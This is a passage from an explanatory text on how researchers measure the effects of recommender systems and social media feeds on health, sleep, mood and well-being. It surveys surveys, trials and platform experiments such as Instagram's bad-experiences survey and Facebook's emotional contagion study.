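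The Food4Me trial tested a related kind of system, which gives personalised dietary advice over the internet. Carlos Celis-Morales and colleagues (2017) gave adults in seven European countries either this advice or standard guidelines. After six months, the personalised group scored 1.27 points higher on a 100-point index of healthy eating. Tailoring the advice to blood tests or genes as well as diet brought no clear further gain. The participants reported their own diets, and people who have just been advised to eat less red meat may remember eating less of it than they did.

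Changing the order of a list can affect choices, and personal advice can slightly improve what people say they eat. Neither finding shows that recommending healthier food changes people's weight.

### How researchers test health recommenders

Systematic reviews suggest that most studies of health recommenders do not measure health outcomes. In *Health Recommender Systems*, De Croon, Van Houdt and colleagues (2021) examined 73 studies of systems for the general public, 34 of which involved no users. The others averaged 59 participants, excluding one study of 8,057. Only 17 studies reported their duration, which averaged 68 days.

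De Croon and colleagues found six randomised trials, but even these often measured something other than health:

- A trial of 8,057 people counted how often they opened an app.
- A trial of 120 smokers compared their ratings of messages about quitting.
- A trial of 40 people checked how accurately a diet system classified them.
- Two trials, of 387 and 120 people, used questionnaires on well-being and stress.
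- One trial lasted more than three months and measured blood glucose, but did not report how many people took part.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in the 51 studies they reviewed for *Development and Evaluation of Health Recommender Systems*. Thirty-two used offline tests, and ten assessed clinical effectiveness.

Two reviews from 2026 cover food in more detail. Forberger, Reisch and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Digital Nudges and Recommender Systems for Obesity Prevention*, included only systems that researchers had tried on people. They found 94 evaluations. At least 37 of these had 30 participants or fewer, and seven were randomised trials. Only 25 gave a duration, ranging from a week to three years. Although 68 evaluations reported positive results, "positive" could mean that users liked the system or found it easy to use. Forberger and colleagues warn that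 a recommender that learns from a user's choices may drift towards less healthy food, so a good nutrition score at launch may not last.

*Diet-Related Health Recommender Systems for Patients With Chronic Health Conditions* (Dong, Yun and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 systems for people with illnesses such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Researchers had evaluated nine of them on accuracy and only one on its effect in real life. That evaluation was an observational study of 96 older adults, and none of the 15 studies examined how a system affected patients' eating over time. Bad recommendations can also endanger patients, and Dong and colleagues point out that few systems consider interactions between food and medicines. For example, vitamin K can interfere with the blood thinner warfarin.

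Physical activity is easier to record than food because a phone or wristband can count steps. *Implementation of Behavior Change Theories and Techniques for Physical Activity*, a 2025 review, covers systems that use such data to decide when to prompt someone to move. Of its 29 studies, 14 reported effects on activity and four were randomised trials. The programmes lasted 13 weeks on average.

Forberger's team searched for studies up to October 2023 and Dong's up to October 2024, so neither review could include trials from 2025 or 2026. Most earlier trials had far fewer than the 4,800 people needed to detect the half-kilogram difference in the recipe example.

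### Comparing users with non-users

Even a study that measures health can give the wrong answer if it compares the wrong people. Felfernig and colleagues propose this formula for "health improvement through recommendation":

HIRec = (M_with − M_without) / M_without

M_with is the average of some health measure among people who use the recommender, and M_without is the average among people who don't. If users of a walking app take 8,000 steps a day and non-users take 6,400, HIRec is (8,000 − 6,400) / 6,400, a gain of 25%.

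But people who download a walking app may already like walking. If the users averaged 7,800 steps before they joined, they gained only 200 steps, or 2.6%, and most of the 25% difference existed before they used the app.

A baseline for both groups improves the comparison. If non-users went from 6,350 steps to 6,400 over the same period, they gained 50 without the app, so the estimated effect is 200 − 50 = 150 steps. If non-users had instead dropped by 300 steps as winter set in, the estimate would be 500, because the app may have prevented a similar drop among its users. Both estimates assume the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the app. That assumption is doubtful if many users joined in January, just after resolving to get fit.

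Random assignment removes the need for that assumption. The company could recruit 2,000 people who want the app, give it to a random half and ask the rest to wait six months. Suppose 600 of the first 1,000 keep using it and average 8,300 steps, while the 400 who give up average 7,300. The average for all 1,000 is 7,900. If the waiting group averages 7,850, the estimated effect of offering the app is 50 steps, and HIRec correctly gives 0.6%. Counting only the 600 who stayed would put the gain at 450 steps, mostly because keen walkers are less likely to give up. Both groups also need the same kind of step counter, since a wristband records steps that a phone left on a desk misses.

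Baseline measurements remain useful in a randomised trial because they account for some of the differences between people. Minnow, the invented video service, needed about 19,000 sleep diaries in each half of its test. If teenagers' sleep before the test correlates at 0.7 with their sleep during it, adjusting for the earlier figure cuts the variance to 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of its original value. About 9,700 diaries in each half would then be enough.

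The sign of HIRec can also be misleading. Felfernig and colleagues suggest body mass index as one possible measure. If users average 26 and non-users 27, HIRec is −3.7%, which looks like a decline in health, although a lower figure is usually better for people in that range. For an underweight teenager, a lower figure would be harmful. An evaluator therefore has to specify which direction counts as an improvement for which people.

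### Late-night feeds and sleep

Social media and video feeds can affect health by keeping people awake, even though they aren't designed to improve it. Much of the evidence comes from surveys that ask about both phone use and sleep. Holly Scott and colleagues (2019) analysed answers from 11,872 British adolescents aged 13 to 15. Those who said they used social media for at least five hours a day had about twice the odds of falling asleep late on school nights, compared with average users. However, people misjudge both their screen time and their sleep, and some may use their phones because they can't sleep.

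Matthew Christensen and colleagues (2016) used an app instead of self-reports to record when the phone screens of 653 adults were on. Heavier use around bedtime was associated with poorer sleep, which participants still reported themselves. In a randomised trial with 38 people, Jing-wen He and colleagues (2020) asked half of them to avoid their phones for 30 minutes before bed. After four weeks, this group reported falling asleep sooner and sleeping longer. The trial is better evidence that phone use before bed affects sleep, although the group knew what the researchers hoped to find.

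Bradley Brosnan and colleagues (2024) filmed the evenings of 79 New Zealanders aged 11 to 14 and measured their sleep with motion sensors, which avoided self-reports almost entirely. Screen use in the two hours before bed had little connection with how long they slept, but each extra ten minutes of interactive use in bed was associated with about nine minutes less sleep. The link was particularly strong for games, so a company can't use a study of "screen time" to work out how much of the lost sleep is due to its feed, let alone to how it ranks videos.

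To find out how a feed affects sleep, a company would have to compare sleep between users who randomly receive different versions of it. The company could easily start with its own logs, but these miss what teenagers watch after they close the app. With users' permission, a log of all activity on the phone would include that. If someone last touches the phone at 12:40 a.m. and next touches it at 7:10 a.m., they probably slept for at most six and a half hours. But the log can't show how long they lay awake, or whether they switched to a laptop.

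Wristbands can help measure sleep, but they usually infer it partly from a lack of movement, and a person watching videos in bed hardly moves. If a new feed keeps teenagers watching for 20 minutes longer and the wristband counts half of that time as sleep, the company will measure a loss of 10 minutes of sleep instead of 20. Random assignment doesn't fix this error, because the error is larger in the group with the new feed. Combining the wristband data with the app's record of scrolling does fix it, because people are awake while they scroll.

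Wearables measure mood less directly than physical health. Site and Lipping (2026), in *AI-Driven Analysis of the Effects of Recreational Activities to Well-Being*, explain that physical well-being is easier to measure objectively, while software usually estimates stress or anxiety with models trained on questionnaires. A wristband's stress score therefore still depends on self-reports.

### When to recommend nothing

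The best recommendation may be none at all, for example when the sleep lost to another video at midnight outweighs the video's value. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, apply this idea to trips to restaurants, parks and museums. They define the value of a trip as the enjoyment it brings minus the time and money it takes to get there, so a popular restaurant across town may not be worth an hour in traffic, even if the person would love it.

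They propose two rules for deciding when to withhold a recommendation. The first allows a recommendation only if the trip is likely enough to be worth its cost. Suppose a museum has an expected enjoyment of 6 and a travel cost of 5, and the difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The chance that the trip is worthwhile is about 69%, so the rule allows the recommendation if the required chance is 60% but not if it is 80%.

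The second rule limits expected regret, meaning how much better the person could have done elsewhere. If a nearby park would bring a net benefit of 3 and the museum only 1, the regret is 2. A system with a regret limit of 1 won't suggest the museum, even though the trip would probably be worthwhile. It suggests another place that passes the rule or, if none does, makes no suggestion and lets the person choose.

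Uğurel and Yabe tested the rules on 250 simulated travellers in an imaginary city. They ran the simulation for 60 days and compared each traveller's last leisure trip with the one the traveller would have made without a recommender.

| System | Average net benefit | Worse off | Better off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No recommender | 0.052 | – | – |
| Standard recommender | 0.089 | 39.7% | 43.8% |
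| 60% chance required | 0.231 | 32.2% | 51.0% |
| Regret limit | 0.242 | 31.3% | 51.8% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 27.8% | 53.4% |

The standard recommender raised the average benefit slightly but left almost as many travellers worse off as better off. The regret limit cut the share who were worse off by about a fifth (roughly 30% according to the paper's text). With the limit, the system withheld suggestions on 45% of occasions, compared with 33% for the standard system. Stricter limits worked less well because they made the system withhold good suggestions too.

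No real travellers took part, and Uğurel and Yabe acknowledge that they have not checked their assumptions about behaviour against data from individuals. The rules also have an advantage, since they use the same definition of a good trip as the simulation that scores them. A company could test the rules on real people by randomly withholding some recommendations and asking everyone afterwards whether their outing was worth it. A video service would find the rules harder to apply, because it can't look up how much sleep someone will lose by watching one more video, as a travel app can look up how long a drive takes.

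## Measuring mood, life satisfaction and experience

Researchers mostly have to ask people whether they are content, because no device records it. The questions can cover a person's whole life, the past two weeks, the present moment or a single video. How someone's life is going matters more than what they thought of a video, but a recommender has much less influence on it.

### Scales for mood and life satisfaction

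| Instrument | Sample question or statement | Scoring | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WHO-5 | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | Five answers from 0 to 5, added up and multiplied by 4 | Last two weeks |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" | Five answers from 1 to 7, added up | Life as a whole |
| PERMA Profiler | "How often do you become absorbed in what you are doing?" | 23 answers from 0 to 10, averaged by topic | Mostly "in general" |
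| Repeated phone survey | "How happy do you feel right now?" | Often 0 to 100, several times a day | This moment |
| Item-level survey | "Was this video worth your time?" | Share who answer yes | One item |

The World Health Organization's WHO-5 has five statements, which cover feeling cheerful, calm and active, waking up rested and having an interesting daily life. People rate each statement from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"). The score is the sum of the ratings multiplied by 4, so someone who answers 3, 3, 2, 2 and 4 scores 14 × 4 = 56 out of 100.

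In a 2015 review of research on the scale, Christian Winther Topp and colleagues treat a change of 10 points as clinically meaningful and a score of 50 or below as a reason to check for depression. Scores move in steps of 4, so an individual's score has to change by at least 12 to meet the first criterion. If the same respondent later answers 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3, the score is 44, which meets both criteria.

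Ed Diener and colleagues published the Satisfaction with Life Scale in 1985. Totals run from 5 to 35, and 20 is neutral. Respondents rate statements such as "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing," so the scale suits studies that last for years.

The PERMA Profiler, which Julie Butler and Margaret Kern published in 2016, gives separate scores for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. "Engagement" here means absorption in an activity, and one question is how often people lose track of time while doing something they enjoy. A service that kept people happily scrolling until 1 a.m. might raise this score. Anyone who uses the Profiler to judge a feed should report the five scores separately, because an average could hide a fall in relationships behind a rise in engagement.

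Repeated phone surveys depend much less on memory. Ethan Kross and colleagues (2013) texted 82 people five times a day for two weeks and found that the more people used Facebook between two texts, the worse they tended to feel at the second. Such surveys can detect a bad hour that a two-week summary would miss. But answering them is tiring, and people may ignore a text when they are busy or upset.

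Item-level surveys assess recommendations most directly, because each answer concerns a specific recommended item. But the answers can't be combined to show how someone judges the whole visit. A viewer may find each of forty videos worth watching and still regret spending two hours on them.

### Asking about experiences on a platform

Between a single video and a whole life are questions about what has happened to someone on a platform. The Neely Social Media Index, from the University of Southern California, tracks American adults' answers to four of them. For each platform they use, people say whether in the last 28 days they have:

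- experienced a meaningful connection with others
- learned something useful or important
- witnessed or experienced something that affected them negatively
- seen content they consider bad for the world.

The result is the share of a platform's users who answer yes to each question. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, the measurement plan for an experiment with alternative feeds, pairs these questions with the WHO-5 and shortens the period they cover to two weeks. It groups the questions about connection and negative experiences under well-being, and the other two under information.

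A yes-or-no question about whether someone saw anything upsetting counts one upsetting post the same as thirty, and the upsetting thing may have been a private message that no recommender chose. Comparisons between platforms are also hard to interpret. *Negative feelings about life are more common among teens on Instagram* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a survey in which American teenagers described more disrupted sleep and negative comparison on TikTok and Instagram than on YouTube. The feeds could be responsible, but so could differences in who uses each app and what they use it for.

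### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

Meta's Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) is an unusually detailed survey of this kind. Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director who consulted for Instagram from 2019 to 2021, helped create it. He told Tansa, for *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*, that goals based on the harm people experienced kept disappearing when senior executives reviewed them, and that he wanted data good enough to convince management.

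Instagram ran the survey in June and July 2021. The Wall Street Journal put the sample at 238,000 users. Instagram's slides on the results (2024), made public as a court exhibit, describe the design. The survey covered 22 issues, ranging from bullying and unwanted sexual advances to app crashes and too many ads. Each person answered questions about five of them, picked at random, with three possible answers: yes in the last 7 days, yes but longer ago, or no. Each person then answered follow-up questions about one issue they had recently experienced, selected by the software: where it happened, how often, how it felt and what they did about it.

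The survey also included a holdout group of users who had not received recent changes by Instagram's community teams. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point between this group and other users. Users who had received the changes were less likely to report disturbing violence or trouble posting, but more likely to report worrying about how Instagram used their data.

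In the past week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five issues they were asked about. The share was 54.1% among 13- to 15-year-olds and 31.2% among people aged 45 or over. Bejar described the overall figure to Mark Zuckerberg as the share with a "bad or harmful experience", but it includes people whose app had crashed or who thought too few people saw their posts. It also underestimates how many people had any of the 22 issues, since each person was asked about only five. If all the issues were equally common and independent, about 96% of people would have had at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because the same people tend to have several issues.

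Bejar told Zuckerberg in an email that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week and that 39.4% had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts. In notes to *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023), he explains that these were percentages of only the teenagers who had reported some bad experience. Multiplying them by 54.1%, the share who had reported one, gives about 13% and 21% for the whole age group, which match the revised figures in the Wall Street Journal's *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023).

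Better ranking of the feed would prevent only some of this. Of the people who reported unwanted advances, 68.6% said the advances came through direct messages. Almost all came from strangers, though an account recommender may have introduced some of them.

In a 2025 deposition, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic", according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (2026). Meta also estimates prevalence, meaning how often users see content that breaks its rules, but this misses whatever the rules allow. When Bejar's 16-year-old daughter posted about cars, someone told her to get back to the kitchen, which upset her but broke no rule. Bejar also wrote in the email that only 1% of people with a bad experience reported it, and that Instagram removed the content in 2% of those cases. A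 Meta spokesman told the Journal that the company finds both measures useful. That seems right, since prevalence shows how well Meta enforces its rules and surveys show whether the rules cover what bothers people.

### What Twitter users thought of the posts it chose

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked 806 American Twitter users about individual tweets. In February 2023, a browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranker had chosen for each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read these tweets, about twenty in all, in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The random order made it hard for participants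 to guess which tweets the algorithm had picked and tailor their answers to what the researchers might want.

The table shows how the engagement ranker's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

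The engagement ranker's tweets left readers slightly happier (0.12), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, and worsened their opinion of their political opponents. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because companies test whether their feeds bring people back.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranker than with a chronological feed. For political posts, then, the ranking that kept people there longer also chose posts they said they wanted less, as one would expect from Kleinberg and Mullainathan's inversion problem. But participants slightly preferred the engagement ranker's choices overall, so the study is poor support for the popular claim that people dislike algorithmic feeds.

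Stated preferences have their own problems. When the researchers re-sorted each person's twenty tweets by what that person wanted to see, the selection became less angry. But the posts that disappeared were mainly hostile or partisan ones from the other side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about as common as before.

Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they had to judge tweets they might have scrolled past at home. They reported their feelings immediately after each tweet. Feeling angrier for a moment doesn't necessarily make someone's evening worse, so the results can't be converted into points on the WHO-5.

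In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in X's feed with those of its users. They asked 715 American users in autumn 2024 how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats, and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

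Replies are a possible cause. People's likes and reposts fitted their values well, but their replies fitted much less well, perhaps because people reply to argue. X gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues analysed only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and they consider this explanation a theory that still needs to be tested in an experiment.

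### How survey answers go wrong

Unhappy users may ignore a survey or have already left. Suppose 1,000 people use a feed and their WHO-5 scores average 60. A new version drives away 100 of them, whose scores average 30, and changes nobody's mood. The remaining 900 now average 63.3, so the new feed appears to have improved well-being by more than three points. Evaluators can detect this by comparing response rates between the groups in an experiment and by checking the earlier scores and activity of people who don't respond. Weighting the answers to match the whole user base helps only with differences the company has recorded. In Instagram's survey, 67.5% of respondents got as far as stating their age, so the results by age leave out nearly a third of them.

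Memory causes other errors. Douglas Parry and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that compared people's estimates of their media use with logs, and found an average correlation of 0.38. Random errors of that size would make a true correlation of 0.10 between use and mood look like 0.04. If unhappy people overestimate their use more than others do, the error could create a correlation where none exists. Logs avoid these errors for time spent, but they don't record when someone felt humiliated. When asked about the past week, people may include a memorable event from last month because they want to mention it. According to an internal Meta page among Bejar's documents, researchers offered the answer "yes, but more than 7 days ago" to reduce this kind of over-reporting.

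People may also report what they think researchers hope to hear, especially if they know their feed was designed to be kinder. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge planned to place short surveys in the feeds of only half the people in each group. If that half reports more improvement than the other half, even though both have the same feed, the repeated questions probably affected the answers. The comparison can't detect people who guess the study's purpose from the feed itself.

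Small changes in the wording of a survey question can greatly change the results. Instagram's question about bullying covered insults and disrespect as well as threats, so removing "disrespected" could cut the reported rate without making anyone safer. Instagram also asked about unwanted sexual advances without defining them precisely.

The order of questions also affects answers. In an experiment by Fritz Strack and colleagues (1988), students' general happiness was strongly correlated with how often they went on dates when the dating question came first, but there was almost no correlation when the happiness question came first. Later research found that such effects are usually much smaller. It still makes sense to put the WHO-5 before any questions about Instagram, and to test a new wording on a random half of respondents before adopting it.

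Some scales are too broad to detect a feed's effects. Suppose a new ranking cuts the share of users who have an upsetting experience in a two-week period from 30% to 25%, and each person spared gains 10 points on the WHO-5. That is a large benefit for those people, but the average score rises by only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 20, a company would need about 34,000 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the rise, but only about 1,700 in each group for the same chance of detecting the fall in upsetting experiences. An unchanged WHO-5 average in a study of 2,000 people is weak evidence that a feed does no harm.

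Even an accurate average can hide people who react badly. Ine Beyens and colleagues (2020) questioned 63 Dutch adolescents six times a day for a week. After passively using social media, 46% tended to feel better, 10% to feel worse and 44% to feel no different. Each adolescent gave about 34 answers, so some of these differences are probably due to chance, and the study can't reliably identify which adolescents feel worse.

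A more dependable method is to compare how many people in each group had a large fall in their WHO-5 score. If scores naturally fluctuate between surveys with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 25% of people will drop by at least 10 points even if their feed stays the same. If 27% of people with the new feed drop that much, that is about 2 more people in every 100. The company would need around 10,000 people in each group to be fairly sure of detecting a difference of that size.

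### When low mood shapes the feed

None of these corrections shows whether gloomy feeds make people unhappy or unhappy people end up with gloomy feeds. Someone who has just been through a break-up might be twice as likely to finish a video about heartbreak as any other video. If such videos start at 10% of her feed and the software chooses each new batch in proportion to what she finishes, their share rises to 18%, then 31%, then 47%. A survey would then find a sad person whose feed is nearly half heartbreak videos, even if the videos had no effect on her mood.

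A recent study of students' feeds can't rule this out. According to epocrates' *Content, not screen time, tied to depression* (2026), a summary of research by Carole Leung and colleagues, 60 students watched videos from their own TikTok or Instagram accounts and trending videos from new accounts. Students with more depressive symptoms had fewer positive and more negative videos about friendships and romance in their own feeds, even after the researchers accounted for total screen time. Scalp electrodes recorded a pattern that researchers associate with negative emotion when these students watched videos from their own accounts, but not when they watched the trending videos.

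This suggests that research on screen time alone misses something important. But the researchers measured feeds and symptoms at the same time, so the videos may have worsened the students' mood, their mood may have influenced what the algorithm recommended, or both. Participants also liked their own recommendations more than the trending videos, so a survey about individual videos might have revealed no problem.

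There is better evidence that mood affects what people choose. *One-shot intervention reduces online engagement with distorted content* (Hasan, Epping and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a simulated version of Twitter, people with more depressive symptoms tended to prefer posts expressing unrealistically negative thinking.

In *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, Kelly and Sharot (2024) asked participants to rate their mood before and after browsing the web. Those who began in a worse mood visited pages with more negative text, and those who read more negative text felt worse afterwards, even allowing for their initial mood. In a further experiment, the researchers changed people's mood or the pages they read, and concluded that each affects the other. Participants chose their own pages in the browsing studies, so the results don't show how much a recommender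 adds to these effects.

Following people for longer can show which change tends to come first. *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) describes a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents. Compulsive social media use and depressive symptoms appeared to reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls, but the researchers found no such cycle for anxiety. Something else, such as bullying at school, could still cause both compulsive use and depressive symptoms, one after the other. Compulsive use also describes a person's habits, which may have little to do with how an app ranks its videos.

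### Can software infer mood instead?

Surveys are slow and most users ignore them, so companies may prefer to use software to estimate mood from data they already have. This works best for judging the tone of a text. Kelly and Sharot scored web pages with a dictionary that rates words as positive or negative. Two other methods gave similar scores, but the dictionary matched human ratings of the pages slightly better, so they chose it. In a small eye-tracking test, the tone of a whole page also reflected the tone of the parts people looked at most.

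The tone of what people read is only weakly related to their mental health. In Kelly and Sharot's studies, the negativity of the text people read had a correlation of about 0.13 with symptoms of poor mental health, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in those symptoms.

What people write is somewhat more informative. Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues (2018) studied the Facebook posts and medical records of 683 consenting hospital patients. Given one patient who was later diagnosed with depression and one who wasn't, their model scored the first higher about 69% of the time. A model this accurate can correctly classify roughly 64% of each group. If 100 out of 1,000 users were depressed, it would flag 64 of them, along with 324 users who weren't depressed.

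A company comparing two feeds needs only averages, and individual errors can cancel out over millions of users, but the averages can still be wrong. Facebook once published a "Gross National Happiness" index based on positive and negative words in status updates. The index rose on holidays, as expected, but Ning Wang and colleagues (2014) compared it with Facebook users' scores on the Satisfaction with Life Scale and concluded that it was not a valid measure of mood or well-being. People may post cheerful messages at Christmas because it is customary.

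Attempts to infer mood from behaviour have had mixed results. Robert LiKamWa and colleagues (2013) reported that a model using calls, messages, app use and location could estimate a person's daily mood with 93% accuracy after two months of training on that person's data. Joost Asselbergs and colleagues (2016) found that a similar method, tested on 27 students, did no better than simple guesses, such as always predicting a student's average mood. Such guesses can be accurate because many people's moods change little from day to day, so any claim of high accuracy should be compared with them.

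Researchers could also record brain activity. *EEG reveals the cognitive impact of polarized content* (2025) reports that a week of polarised short videos led to distinct patterns of brain activity. But hardly any users will wear electrodes at home, and researchers still need people's own reports to know what they feel when a pattern appears.

Language models can now label posts cheaply and fairly well. Milli and colleagues had GPT-4 label the anger, political leaning and hostility of the tweets in their audit, and its labels led to the same broad conclusions as the participants' answers. But they used GPT-4 only to judge the tweets and relied on the participants to report how they felt as readers. The emotion in a tweet can differ a lot from the emotion it causes. For political tweets, the effect on readers' anger was half the effect on authors' anger. The same furious post may make one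 reader angry and another laugh. GPT-4 also saw only the text of each tweet, without pictures or links.

Before using inferred mood to compare feeds, a company would have to check the estimates against new survey answers from users of each version, because a model that was accurate with the old feed can be wrong with the new one. For example, if a model has learned that people who scroll after midnight tend to be unhappy, and switching off autoplay reduces late-night scrolling, its estimates of users' happiness will rise. The people who stopped scrolling may be just as unhappy as before.

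## Showing that the recommender caused the effect

A survey can measure people's mood accurately without showing what caused it. Random assignment deals with most rival causes, such as illness or unemployment, but an experiment measures only the difference between the versions it compares. Researchers who study "the effect of the algorithm" have made four quite different comparisons:

| Design | One group gets | The other group gets | What the difference includes |
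| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quitting | No account for some weeks | The platform as usual | Ranking, friends, messages, adverts and time spent |
| Time-ordered feed | The newest posts first | The company's ranking | The choice between two rankings, and any change in time spent |
| Re-ranking | The company's feed with some posts moved, removed or added | The company's feed as it is | One chosen change to the feed |
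| Long holdout | An old or simplified version | The current version | Everything the company has changed for the second group |

### Quitting a platform

Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. About 61% would do it for less than $102, and the researchers paid a random subset of them to do so. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day, watched more television and spent more time with friends and family. They knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarised. Their score on an index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations (SD).

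Allcott and colleagues (2025) ran a larger pair of experiments before the 2020 election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 SD better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first week. The difference for Instagram was 0.041 SD, but it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of effects they had tested (Reason, 2025). Exploratory analysis suggested that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect.

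These experiments are good evidence that some people feel slightly better without Facebook, but they test access to the platform, not how it ranks posts. A person who quits loses the feed, but also invitations, family arguments and an hour of phone use. Better ranking might produce all of the 0.06 SD improvement or none of it. It might even produce a larger improvement, since people who quit also give up whatever they liked about Facebook. Participants also know they have quit, and may expect to feel better.

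### Replacing the ranking with time order

To study the ranking itself, researchers can keep people on the platform and show them the newest posts first. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment, run in cooperation with Meta for three months around the 2020 election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part.

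Guess and colleagues found that people with time-ordered feeds spent much less time on both platforms. These people saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly. Well-being was not among the main outcomes.

Time order is also a ranking rule, and it favours accounts that post often, so the experiment compared two ranking rules. The switch to time order also changed several things at once. People spent less time online and saw fewer insults, which might have reduced hostility, but they also saw more politics, which might have increased it. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) noted in a letter to *Science* that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the control group did not have Facebook's normal ranking for part of the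 experiment.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of turning the algorithm on and off. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or time-ordered feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. Among the 1,206 who had been using the time-ordered feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more engaged, and their views on policy and current news became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Among the 3,759 who started with the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on these views.

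A likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists. Someone who finds an account through the algorithm usually keeps following it after switching the algorithm off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss an effect that occurred years earlier. But the people who had chosen the time-ordered feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than the others. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, though Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that personality could still explain some of it.

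They also asked about life satisfaction and found no significant effect on well-being. Estimated well-being was 0.03 SD worse after switching the algorithm on and 0.01 SD worse after switching it off.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

Researchers can also change one kind of post and leave the rest of the feed unchanged. Facebook did this to 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

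Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. The software hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group of users and some of their friends' negative posts from another. The share hidden ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on the user. For control groups, it hid a similar number of posts at random.

Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers did not ask anyone how they felt, and people may copy the tone of their friends' posts without sharing the mood. Facebook's happiness index, which also counted words, was a poor measure of well-being.

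The users did not know about the experiment. According to the paper, they had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Kashmir Hill of *Forbes* then reported that Facebook had added "research" to this policy four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where two of the authors had worked on the study, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review it, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In an expression of concern, the journal, *PNAS*, accepted that a private company did not have to follow the federal rules on human research, but said that Facebook's practices might not have fully respected informed consent and the right to opt out.

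The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and others defended the research in *Nature*. They pointed out that companies constantly alter feeds without asking users, and feared the outcry would make companies keep their experiments secret. That is a good argument for publishing results, but it doesn't explain why Facebook could not have asked for volunteers.

### Re-ranking through a browser extension

Academics can now re-rank consenting users' feeds without the platform's help. Participants install a browser extension that intercepts the posts the platform sends to their computer and rearranges them before they appear.

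Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used this method on X in summer 2024, in two parallel experiments with 1,256 people in total. They reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025 under a different title. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan hostility and support for violence, and flagged posts with at least four. The extension left all feeds unchanged for three days, then altered the treatment groups' feeds for seven. One experiment moved flagged posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91%. The other added flagged posts, which increased exposure by 23%.

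After the week with fewer flagged posts, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen more of these posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. Short surveys inside the feed also showed changes in emotion, measured in points out of 100:

| Emotion | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness | −3.7 | +4.4 |
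| Calm and excitement | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The survey after the experiment showed no significant effect on emotions, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the changes were probably short-lived. The in-feed and final surveys could also have given different results because their questions differed. In the experiment that removed hostile posts, the in-feed survey appeared just after such a post for the control group and in the same place without the post for the treatment group, so it recorded immediate reactions. In the final survey, people reported how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media that week, choosing from only five answers. Neither survey measured general well-being.

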